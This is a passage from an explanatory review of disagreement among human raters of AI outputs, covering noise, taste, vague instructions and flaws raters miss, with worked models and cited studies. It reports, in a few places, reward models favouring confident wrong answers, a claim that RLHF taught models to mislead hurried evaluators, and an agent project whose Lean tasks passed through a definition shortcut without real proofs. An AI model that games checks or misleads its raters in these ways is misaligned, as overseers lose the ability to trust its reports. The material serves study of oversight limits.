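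Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, separated these situations in 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three people judged that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers, and that the two outputs in 26 of the pairs were paraphrases of each other. For each pair, they also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each output. The correlation between their average estimates and the predictions of a widely used reward model was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. It was almost the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for distinguishable outputs (0.64).

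Padmakumar and colleagues describe paraphrases as a second dimension of subjectivity on which reward models do badly, but these results support only the claim about prompts with several correct answers. Even that evidence is indirect, because it uses three people's guesses about a population instead of the population's votes.

Taste may cause less disagreement in ordinary training data than in a mixed sample like this one, because developers usually draw both outputs from the same model, and a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended prompts and settings that encourage variety. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to a prompt had an average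 similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Such measures mainly track content, though, so two answers with the same ideas could still differ in length or layout, and raters care about both.

### Ten causes in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what raters disagree about. It uses the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined judgments. Most prompts in both datasets came from real users.

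MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair and 189 raters in all. For each pair, the raters either declared a tie or said which response they preferred and whether it was significantly or slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair from a pool of roughly 1,000. Its raters scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

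A pair counted as diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Many pairs had more than one cause, so each column of percentages below adds up to about 160%.

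| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot |
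| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | One response lists ways to discipline a pet physically and the other objects |
| Refusal over capability | 4% | 4% | One response attempts a garbled sum and the other says it can't |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
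| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two differently worded objections to a loaded question about Latinos |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory |

To check the coding, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa for an exact match of all the causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Agreement was 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that gives partial credit when two sets of causes overlap. This agreement is reasonable for a task with ten overlapping labels, but the researchers often chose different causes for the same pair.

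Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of noise, and that more than 75 percent involve factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. They also find that standard reward models favor one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. The list of factors suggests what tastes might differ over, but it doesn't establish how much of the disagreement is taste.

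One problem is that none of the ten causes is random error by the rater. "Errors" in the table means mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts. The researchers looked for a sensible reason for each disagreement, and nearly any two responses differ in some way that could be given as the reason. They didn't code a comparison group of pairs on which raters agreed. If 40 percent of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little of the disagreement.

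The rates of divergence don't count against random error either. If four raters have identical tastes and each chooses the response they all favor 88 percent of the time (a Bradley-Terry score gap of 2), at least one of them will dissent on 40 percent of such pairs. That is close to the 39 percent in MultiPref. This calculation ignores ties and the rule about slight preferences, but it shows how easily random error can make a panel of four disagree.

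The figures for errors are probably too low as well. Zhang and colleagues note that raters can struggle to detect errors or disagree about how serious they are. The same is true of the researchers who coded the pairs. If the coders overlooked a false claim in a long response, they would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. The samples were also small. If the percentages come from the 100 pairs in each working set, the true share of errors in HelpSteer2 could be between about 16 and 33 percent.

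More information would resolve some of the disagreements labeled "individual preferences." The raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. When half of them think the user wanted a role-play and the other half think the user wanted a usable command line, they may share the same tastes and differ only in their guesses, which a sentence from the user would settle. The same applies to some disagreements about complexity, since the right technical level for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the reader knows.

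The most important limitation for close pairs is the rule that removed pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Every rater found those pairs nearly equal, and random error and non-attitudes are most likely in such cases. In each remaining pair, at least one rater had a strong preference. The finding that most disagreement comes from taste or underspecified prompts therefore can't be applied directly to close pairs, where taste could account for a much smaller share.

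Strong votes on both sides are better evidence of a difference in taste, because a rater who finds two responses nearly equal should rarely call either one significantly better. In MultiPref, 11 percent of all pairs, or a little over a quarter of the diverging pairs, had significant preferences in both directions. In most of the other diverging pairs, one side had a strong preference and the other had only slight ones. With four raters per pair, that could easily happen by chance even if two groups of raters had strong opposing preferences.

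In HelpSteer2, the figure was 15 percent of all pairs, or more than 60 percent of the diverging ones. But HelpSteer2's raters never said they strongly preferred any response. A rater unsure whether to give one response a 4 or a 5, and the other a 3 or a 4, might give them 5 and 3, which the researchers would count as a significant preference.

### Twenty-five ratings per answer

A panel of four can't show whether a 3 to 1 vote reflects a population that splits 75 to 25 or one that splits 55 to 45. Jiang and colleagues collected far more judgments per item and chose items on which tastes could easily differ. They took 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service, and pooled answers from many models. They sorted the answers to each prompt into 15 clusters by content and picked one from each, so the chosen answers differed in substance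 and not just in wording.

Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of 500 pairs. In all, 2,296 people took part. Those comparing pairs could say that one answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were similar or hard to tell apart.

The votes were widely spread, and on some pairs the five options received nearly equal support. About as many people called the first answer much better as called the second much better. Differences in taste would produce this pattern when the answers differ in kind. Random error is a weaker explanation than usual, because people with no preference could have said the answers were similar.

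Random error isn't ruled out, though. Raters were told to follow their intuition when unsure, and the 25 judgments of each pair came from different people, so we can't tell whether anyone would have made the same choice twice. Entropy, the researchers' main measure of spread, also treats "much better" and "slightly better" as different answers, so a pair can have fairly high entropy even when every rater prefers the same output.

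Jiang and colleagues then tested how well AI systems match the average human rating. Across all 750 answers, the average correlation was 0.33 for six reward models and 0.31 for AI raters. The match was weaker among answers of similar quality. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model asked for an overall score, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.28 after the researchers removed the fifth of answers with the most extreme human ratings. The researchers suggest that models handle finer distinctions badly because they learn mostly from pairs that differ clearly in quality.

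Much of the fall in correlation would happen even if the AI rater were equally accurate on every answer. Correlation measures how well one set of scores tracks the variation in another, and removing extreme ratings leaves less variation to track. If the average human ratings follow a bell curve, dropping the highest and lowest tenths reduces their standard deviation by about a third. That alone would lower a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.30.

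The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers selected similar answers. When they kept the 40 percent of answers with the closest ratings across all prompts, the reward models' average correlation dropped from 0.33 to 0.10. When they kept the closest 40 percent within each prompt, which preserves the variation between prompts, it dropped only to 0.30.

The evidence that AI systems do worse on disputed answers is mixed. The researchers ranked answers by six different measures of disagreement. For the 120 most disputed answers, the reward models' average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.36 depending on the measure, compared with 0.33 for all the answers. For AI raters, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.34, compared with 0.31. Some of the correlations for the 30 most disputed answers are near zero or negative, but by one measure the reward models did better on those 30 than on the full set.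 With only 30 answers, any of these correlations could be off by more than 0.3.

Jiang and colleagues argue more convincingly that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people with different tastes like equally on average. In the vaccine example, an AI rater whose training gave it the specialists' weights would score A 4.5 points above B. It would agree with every specialist and disagree with every newcomer, and it would be wrong about the average preference across both groups. Asking it again would produce the same gap, because the gap comes from fixed weights and not from random error.

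### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters with identical values may still disagree if the question is vague. Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters decide what "helpful" meant. One rater might have taken it to mean solving the user's problem, and another to mean giving accurate information even if it didn't solve the problem. In the model above, these raters have different weights, just as if they had different tastes. But their disagreement comes from the vague question, and explaining what the developer meant would resolve it.

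*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and lists unclear task formulation separately from raters' preferences. It also warns that these sources interact. For instance, an ambiguous phrase may lead people from different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways.

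*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers evidence that disagreement often comes from the item or the instructions. In the study, people and language models sorted texts into categories. The researchers called a text ambiguous if two human coders disagreed about it, then compared the models' answers with a third person's. The models disagreed with that person mostly on the ambiguous texts. On those texts, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most were more likely to change their answer after a small change in the prompt. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions rather than errors peculiar to a model.

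Sorting texts into categories is a different task from choosing between two answers. Differences in taste would also concentrate disagreement on particular items. If specialists value depth and newcomers value plain language, both groups will choose an answer that is deeper and plainer than the other. Their tastes matter only when one answer is deeper and the other is plainer. A developer would therefore see the same pairs divide raters repeatedly, even if the instructions were clear.

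*Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes the common argument that raters with identical instructions can still disagree because they resolve trade-offs between values differently. Two raters may both understand that an answer should be safe and useful, and still disagree about how much usefulness to give up for a small gain in safety. A definition that only lists the qualities of a good answer leaves that choice to the rater. For example, Jiang and colleagues asked the people who rated single answers whether an answer had high overall quality "for achieving the user's goal". They described each point on the scale but didn't explain how to balance one quality against another.

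The reply shows that raters can disagree even when the instructions are clear, but not how much of the disagreement in existing datasets clearer instructions would remove. A developer could test this by rewriting the question to put accuracy first and brevity second, but agreement would probably rise whether raters had misunderstood "helpful" or had preferred something else, because people can follow a rule that doesn't match their own preferences. Also asking the same raters which answer they would rather have received helps to separate the two explanations. Raters who had only misread the question should choose the same answer both times, while those with different tastes will follow the rule for the first question and their own preference for the second.

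## Disagreement as flaws that raters miss

Raters who share tastes and understand the question can still choose the worse output, because they can judge only what they notice. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". It opens files in that folder and refuses files on the desktop, so a rater who tried one of each would probably approve it. But the path "/safedir-private/passwords" begins with the same characters, so the function would open that file too.

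A rater has missed a flaw if noticing it would have changed their choice. The oversight ceiling is the level of output quality above which a given group of raters, with the time and tools they have, no longer detect the flaws that matter. Better models are more likely to exceed this ceiling because they make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves a larger share that raters miss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, so the people comparing its answers can find them hard to spot.

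### How a hidden flaw changes the vote

Suppose output A has a serious flaw and output B doesn't. A share d of raters notice the flaw and choose B. The other raters don't know about it and choose A at rate s, which depends on how its style compares with B's. Then

share choosing A = (1 − d) · s

If 10 percent of raters notice the flaw in output A and vote against it, and five-sixths of the others prefer A's style, A gets 0.9 × 5/6 = 75 percent of the votes. A reward model that fits this vote split will score A 1.1 points higher than the sound output.

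The table compares that case with one in which the two outputs are equally appealing.

| Share who notice the flaw (d) | Votes for A, equal style (s = 1/2) | Between-rater agreement | Votes for A, better style (s = 5/6) | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 83% | 72.2% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 50.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 58.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 90.5% | 8% | 84.7% |

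With equal style and d = 0.1, the votes split 45 to 55, so the pair looks like any other close pair, although only one output is seriously wrong. If the flawed output has the better style, it wins clearly. In general, it wins whenever d is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.4 when s is 5/6, so the majority can be wrong even if more than a third of raters see the problem.

Agreement therefore doesn't reliably show whether raters are missing flaws. In the last column, read from bottom to top, agreement falls from 85 to 50 percent as the flaw gets harder to see, then rises to 72 percent when nobody sees it. A developer could mistake that rise for a sign that the raters had improved. OpenAI's hired raters also agreed 72 percent of the time on Reddit summaries, and that figure alone can't rule out flaws they all overlooked.

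Searching for disputed pairs would find only some of these cases. If 75 percent of raters would choose the flawed output in a pair, three raters will all choose it 42 percent of the time and all choose the sound one 2 percent of the time. A developer who rechecked only the pairs with a dissenting vote would skip 44 percent of such pairs, and nearly all of those would have the wrong winner. Raters' disagreement can't be detected at all when each pair gets only one vote, as was usually the case for Stiennon and colleagues.

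Collecting more votes reduces random error, because lapses of attention tend to cancel out. But it makes the result worse when raters miss a flaw, because missing it always helps the flawed output. With nine votes, the majority chooses that output 95 percent of the time.

The model leaves out that real raters sometimes see problems that aren't there and that both outputs in a pair may have flaws. Some raters may also notice a flaw and not mind it, in which case their disagreement with other raters is about taste. The formula gives the same result whether the same knowledgeable 10 percent of raters catch every flaw or each rater catches one flaw in ten.

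*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating language models, suggests why s might be high for a flawed answer. Evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-organized answers, fill gaps in them and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. Scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased, contradictory or outdated.

### Why selection leaves hidden flaws behind

A developer who trains on raters' choices is selecting for approval, which removes the flaws raters see and leaves the ones they don't. Imagine eight answers to one prompt in a knockout tournament, with a single rater's vote deciding each match. Each answer has a 20 percent chance of containing a particular flaw. If a share p of the answers in a round are flawed and a flawed answer beats a sound one with probability w, then the share of flawed answers in the next round is

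p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The first term covers matches between two flawed answers, where a flawed answer always wins. The table applies the formula separately to three kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Chance of beating a sound answer (w) | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, in an appealing answer (d = 0.9, s = 5/6) | 8% | 20% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
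| Hidden, in an ordinary answer (d = 0.1, s = 1/2) | 45% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Hidden, in an appealing answer (d = 0.1, s = 5/6) | 75% | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% |

Selection almost eliminates the obvious flaw but barely reduces the hidden flaw in an ordinary answer. The hidden flaw becomes more common only when it comes with something raters like. An invented statistic might become more common, for example, because it makes an answer look well researched. This can happen even if the language model isn't trying to deceive raters.

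Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure through the reward model, which may reward replies that sound knowledgeable even when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two replies to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer. In the other, it confidently explains that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward models strongly preferred the confident reply. This isn't direct evidence about raters. People had written the test replies, and the reward models had learned only from text by language models, so the unfamiliar material may have caused the mistake.

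Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that standard training on human feedback made models better at convincing hurried evaluators but not better at the task. Other researchers later repeated part of the work after fixing what they considered bugs in the training setup, and did not find the effect. The tournament shows what selection would do if raters consistently missed the same kind of flaw, but it can't show how large the effect is in real training.

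### Errors in answers that raters had approved

Broken web links are the simplest example of a flaw that raters can miss. Bai and colleagues' raters often preferred replies that contained them. The researchers had told the raters that "lying isn't helpful", and checking a link takes one click and no expertise. But they did not report how often raters chose such replies or whether the raters had tried the links. Some raters may have missed the flaw because they never clicked, and others may have clicked and not cared because they had a different idea of what makes a good reply.

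In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI measured missed flaws more directly. Their main purpose was to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques ChatGPT's answers to help raters. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors, from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

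The reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote short reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. Much of the shortfall may therefore be due to how thoroughly people reviewed the code rather than their ability to find bugs.

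The planted bugs were also harder than usual. The researchers asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although they did not strictly enforce this. They also tested reviewers on real bugs, but these were easier because the set included only bugs that a rater had already caught. Neither set shows how often raters miss ordinary bugs in a model's code, because neither includes real bugs that everyone missed.

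In another experiment, the researchers re-examined ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. CriticGPT critiqued a large sample of these answers, and whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 percent received similarly poor ratings.

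Unaided second raters would have caught about a quarter of the flaws if both figures applied to the same answers and every problem that the contractors confirmed were real. Both assumptions are doubtful. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which probably contained more flaws than the rest, and the paper doesn't restrict the 6 percent in the same way. OpenAI also acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading a critique of a nonexistent problem. Still, the experiment found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. A split vote would not have revealed them, because the first rater had seen nothing wrong.

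An experiment in the appendix comes closest to the case of a close pair. The researchers had a model write many solutions to difficult programming contest problems, used automatic tests to check which ones worked, and paired one that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and the researchers were able to collect sets of pairs that people struggled to tell apart. Finding those pairs took a lot of sampling, so the result shows that they exist but not how common they are. Taste can't explain the contractors' mistakes, because only one program in each pair works.

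The paper also contains some evidence that missed flaws cause disagreement. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the critiques concerned poorly rated answers from real use. They agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of it. Knowing what was wrong with the code probably helped them agree, but a planted bug may also make the difference between two critiques more obvious.

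### Experts checking newer systems

In studies from 2025 and 2026, experts checked AI output, mostly outside the training of language models. A simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address each error adequately, and 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

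These figures put d between 0.25 and 0.35. If five-sixths of the physicians who missed the flaw preferred the flawed draft's style, that draft would get 54 to 63 percent of the votes. The physicians weren't comparing drafts, though, and a second draft might have helped them notice the flaw. If one reply gives a dose of 5 milligrams and the other gives 50, a rater can tell that something needs checking. That benefit is smaller when both replies come from the same model, as they usually do in training data, because they may share the mistake.

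In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos and then saw an AI rater's scores and reasons. Their instructions were to verify the scores because the AI could be wrong. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale, keeping only errors that a viewer could identify from the video alone. The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors, including 29 percent of the smallest and 55 percent of the largest.

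The experts also objected to 10 percent of the correct scores. If they objected to a similar share of the wrong scores by chance, they actually noticed only about 38 percent of the errors. There were so few errors and videos that these rates could easily be different in another sample. But the experts had already watched and scored every video themselves, which made errors easier to notice.

Other medical studies found that reviewers caught most errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. *For the record*, a 2026 review of clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition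 from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to realize that something is absent. A physician can notice an invented splint because it contradicts what they remember, but a missing warning leaves nothing on the page to notice. An average detection rate across all errors would hide this difference.

Some evidence about the most capable systems comes from mathematics. OpenAI released eleven papers, each claiming progress on a major problem. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every paper, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a rater comparing one of these papers with a weaker one might have made the same choice after learning of the mistake. Liu, who helped develop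 OSVerify, writes in one place that OpenAI's "internal review" missed the mistakes and in another that its internal model did, so it is unclear whether people or an AI system missed them.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined the published scrutiny of ten other results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, all with formal computer-checked proofs. They found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result. One apparent error turned out to be the reviewer's. Software had dropped the bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF, which reversed the symbol's meaning. People who search hard for flaws will sometimes report flaws that don't exist, so a rater's objection isn't proof that an output is flawed.

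### Time, tools and skill

Whether a flaw can be detected depends on the raters, their time and their tools, so the definition of the oversight ceiling specifies all three. Someone eventually found the bugs, the dead links and the mistakes in the mathematics, and the raters might have found them too with more time, better tools or more training. A security specialist might spot the "/safedir" bug in seconds. But a reward model learns from the votes that a developer collected, so it can't learn what better-equipped raters would have chosen.

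Skilled raters miss fewer flaws, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

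Giving raters more time helps only if the developer can do so for every output. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, one of which contains a subtle error. A mathematician who checked them would spend all day confirming correct work and might still miss the one mistake. Raters of strong models face a milder version of this problem. As serious flaws become rarer, each one takes more checking to find, and a rater who rarely finds anything has less reason to keep looking.

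Tools can make a larger difference. OpenAI now describes CriticGPT as a method for simpler tasks that wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewers can explore a whole project and run programs. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step so that people don't have to, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed without a real proof, by using a shortcut in a definition. In another project, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because it was about a class containing nothing but the zero function, and a human reviewer caught the problem. People still have far less to check with Lean, because statements are usually much shorter than proofs.

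The choice of tool matters even among AI systems. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places. In OSVerify, one AI agent suggests possible errors in each part of a proof and another judges whether each is real.

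Finding flaws takes time, tools and skill, which also limits every measurement of missed flaws, because researchers can count only the errors that they planted or that someone later found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test built from 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and they found 24 errors in 13 of them. The test treats the other three proofs as correct because the referees found nothing wrong.

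## Tests that tell the three causes apart

Three invented pairs show why a vote split can't reveal its own cause. Each of them splits a large pool of raters evenly.

On the coin-flip pair, every rater chooses at random. On the taste pair, half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B. On the flaw pair, A has a defect that 40 percent of raters notice, and they all choose B. The other 60 percent like A's style and choose A five times in six, so A's share of the vote is 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 percent.

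| Pair | Votes for A | Between-rater agreement | Same-rater consistency | Votes for A once every rater knows of any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Taste | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Flaw | 50% | 50% | 83% | 0% |

Between-rater agreement is the same for all three because it depends only on the overall split, but same-rater consistency differs. On the flaw pair, the 40 percent of raters who notice the defect always repeat their choice. Each of the others repeats their own choice with probability (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72 percent, so average consistency is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 72 = 83 percent.

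That figure assumes that noticing the flaw is a stable skill and that the remaining raters choose independently each time. If noticing is instead a matter of luck, with every rater having a 40 percent chance on each reading, consistency falls to 50 percent and the flaw pair looks like the coin-flip pair. If noticing and each rater's opinion of A's style are both stable, everyone repeats their choice and the flaw pair looks like the taste pair. Repeating the question can therefore separate random error from taste, but differences in skill can still look like differences in taste. Separating skill from taste requires a test that adds information, as in the last column.

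Even the split in preferences is uncertain when few people vote. In the example from Gooding and Mansoor, 22 raters divided 11 to 11 over the road-trip summaries, but the share of the population that prefers the first summary could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent.

### Repeating the same pairs

Same-rater consistency has a simple relation to between-rater agreement. Give each rater their own chance of choosing A on a particular pair, and let V be the variance of those chances across raters. Then

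same-rater consistency = between-rater agreement + 2V

In Thurstone's model, all raters have the same chance, so V is zero and consistency equals agreement. On the taste pair, half the raters have a chance of 1 and half have a chance of 0, so V is 0.25 and consistency is 50 points higher than agreement. The relation also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer can estimate how much raters stably differ by subtracting average agreement from average consistency.

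Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured both rates for people who labelled texts. The researchers chose 50 disputed items from each of four datasets. The tasks were to spot offensive language, judge sentiment, decide whether one statement follows from another, and decide whether a phrase refers to something. Sixteen crowd workers labelled every item, then labelled them all again two weeks later.

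Two workers gave different labels 33.3 percent of the time, and a single worker contradicted their own earlier label 25.8 percent of the time. By the reasoning behind the formula above, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people arose because each person labelled inconsistently. That is a large share for items chosen because people disagreed about them. But the workers were labelling texts rather than choosing between two answers, and some may have sincerely changed their minds in two weeks.

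Abercrombie and colleagues proposed reading the two rates together. High consistency with low agreement would indicate differing perspectives, and low rates on both would indicate an ambiguous item, a difficult one or careless work. To check this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict either rate, and Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that the experiment had not validated their theory. But the two researchers' agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.47 on one task to 0.02 on another, so the failure may be due more to unreliable labels than to the method. The method also has no separate category for missed flaws, which can produce high or low consistency.

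Few researchers ask the same rater the same question twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported same-rater consistency, more than half of them on machine translation. Most of these studies repeated items within a single session, when raters could still remember their first answers. Two that varied the delay found less consistency after longer delays. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), very few practitioners said they measured consistency, although one called doing so "low-hanging fruit".

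Another practitioner in those interviews pointed out that people's understanding of a task changes as they work. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) contains an example. Raters scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. In the original scores for those 250, no two raters had a correlation stronger than 0.24, positive or negative. The second time, the correlation between the two raters was 0.68, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Raters whose views stay the same can't match each other better than they match themselves, so something had moved both raters the same way between the sessions, such as practice or a clearer idea of the task.

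Repetition also costs money and tires raters. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that the extra work can make people careless. A developer can get a rougher measure without repeating any pair by having each rater compare three outputs two at a time. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has gone in a circle. Coin flips produce a circle a quarter of the time, while a rater who gives every output a fixed score never does. Circles don't prove random error, though, because a rater may judge one pair mainly on length and the next on accuracy.

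### Splitting the variance

Suppose raters report how strongly they prefer A to B, and each rater judges each pair at least twice. The preference of rater j on pair i at occasion t is

m_ijt = P_i + (RP)_ij + O_ijt

P_i is the view of the pair that all raters share. (RP)_ij is the rater-by-pair term, which is the amount by which rater j stably departs from that view. O_ijt is the occasion term, which covers everything that changes from one reading to the next, including random error. The equation leaves out any general habit of favouring A, which a developer can neutralise by deciding at random which output to call A. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

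Var(m) = σ²_P + σ²_RP + σ²_O

Two raters who judge the same pair have only P_i in common, and one rater on two occasions has both P_i and (RP)_ij. Hence

correlation between raters = σ²_P / Var(m)

correlation of a rater with themselves = (σ²_P + σ²_RP) / Var(m)

The difference between the two correlations is the share of variance due to stable differences between raters, and 1 minus the second correlation is the share due to occasion. Separating these two shares requires more than one judgment per rater and pair, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which evaluates AI models and has only one, treats them as a single quantity.

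Psychologists use the method to study beauty. For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. The results below are for the roughly half who followed their own taste.

| Source of variance | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
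| Stable rater-by-item differences | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some raters scoring higher overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remaining error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Leder and colleagues summarise such results with an index, which divides the rater-by-item share by the sum of that share and the share from the raters' common view. The index is 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces, so taste in paintings is much more private than taste in faces.

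This index is misleading for close pairs because it leaves out error and rises whenever the items are alike. Leder and colleagues chose items that varied in appeal because earlier researchers had warned that a uniform set could exaggerate private taste. Close pairs are uniform by definition, since raters find the two outputs in each pair nearly equal. The shared term is therefore close to zero, and the index approaches 1 even if stable differences are tiny and most of the variation is error.

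For close pairs, it makes more sense to compare stable differences with error. Paintings and faces then look much more alike, with stable differences making up 67 percent of the sum of stable differences and error for paintings and 59 percent for faces.

Averages can hide disagreement too. The average correlation between two raters of the paintings was only about 0.2, but Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the group's average is, was 0.92. Averaging the ratings of almost 50 people gives a steady result even when any two of them agree only weakly.

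Another limit of the rater-by-pair term is that it combines taste with skill. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' scores for how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own second scores and at 0.37 with other people's. The study attributes the gap to private taste, which is reasonable for a judgment with no right answer. When raters compare two programs, the same gap could mean that some of them read code better than others.

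The method also works for AI raters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) varied the patient, the model, the prompt template, the format and the view of the data in every combination, so it could estimate 31 separate effects. A developer could use such a design to find out how much of the disagreement between AI raters comes from prompt wording.

### Changing the order or the wording

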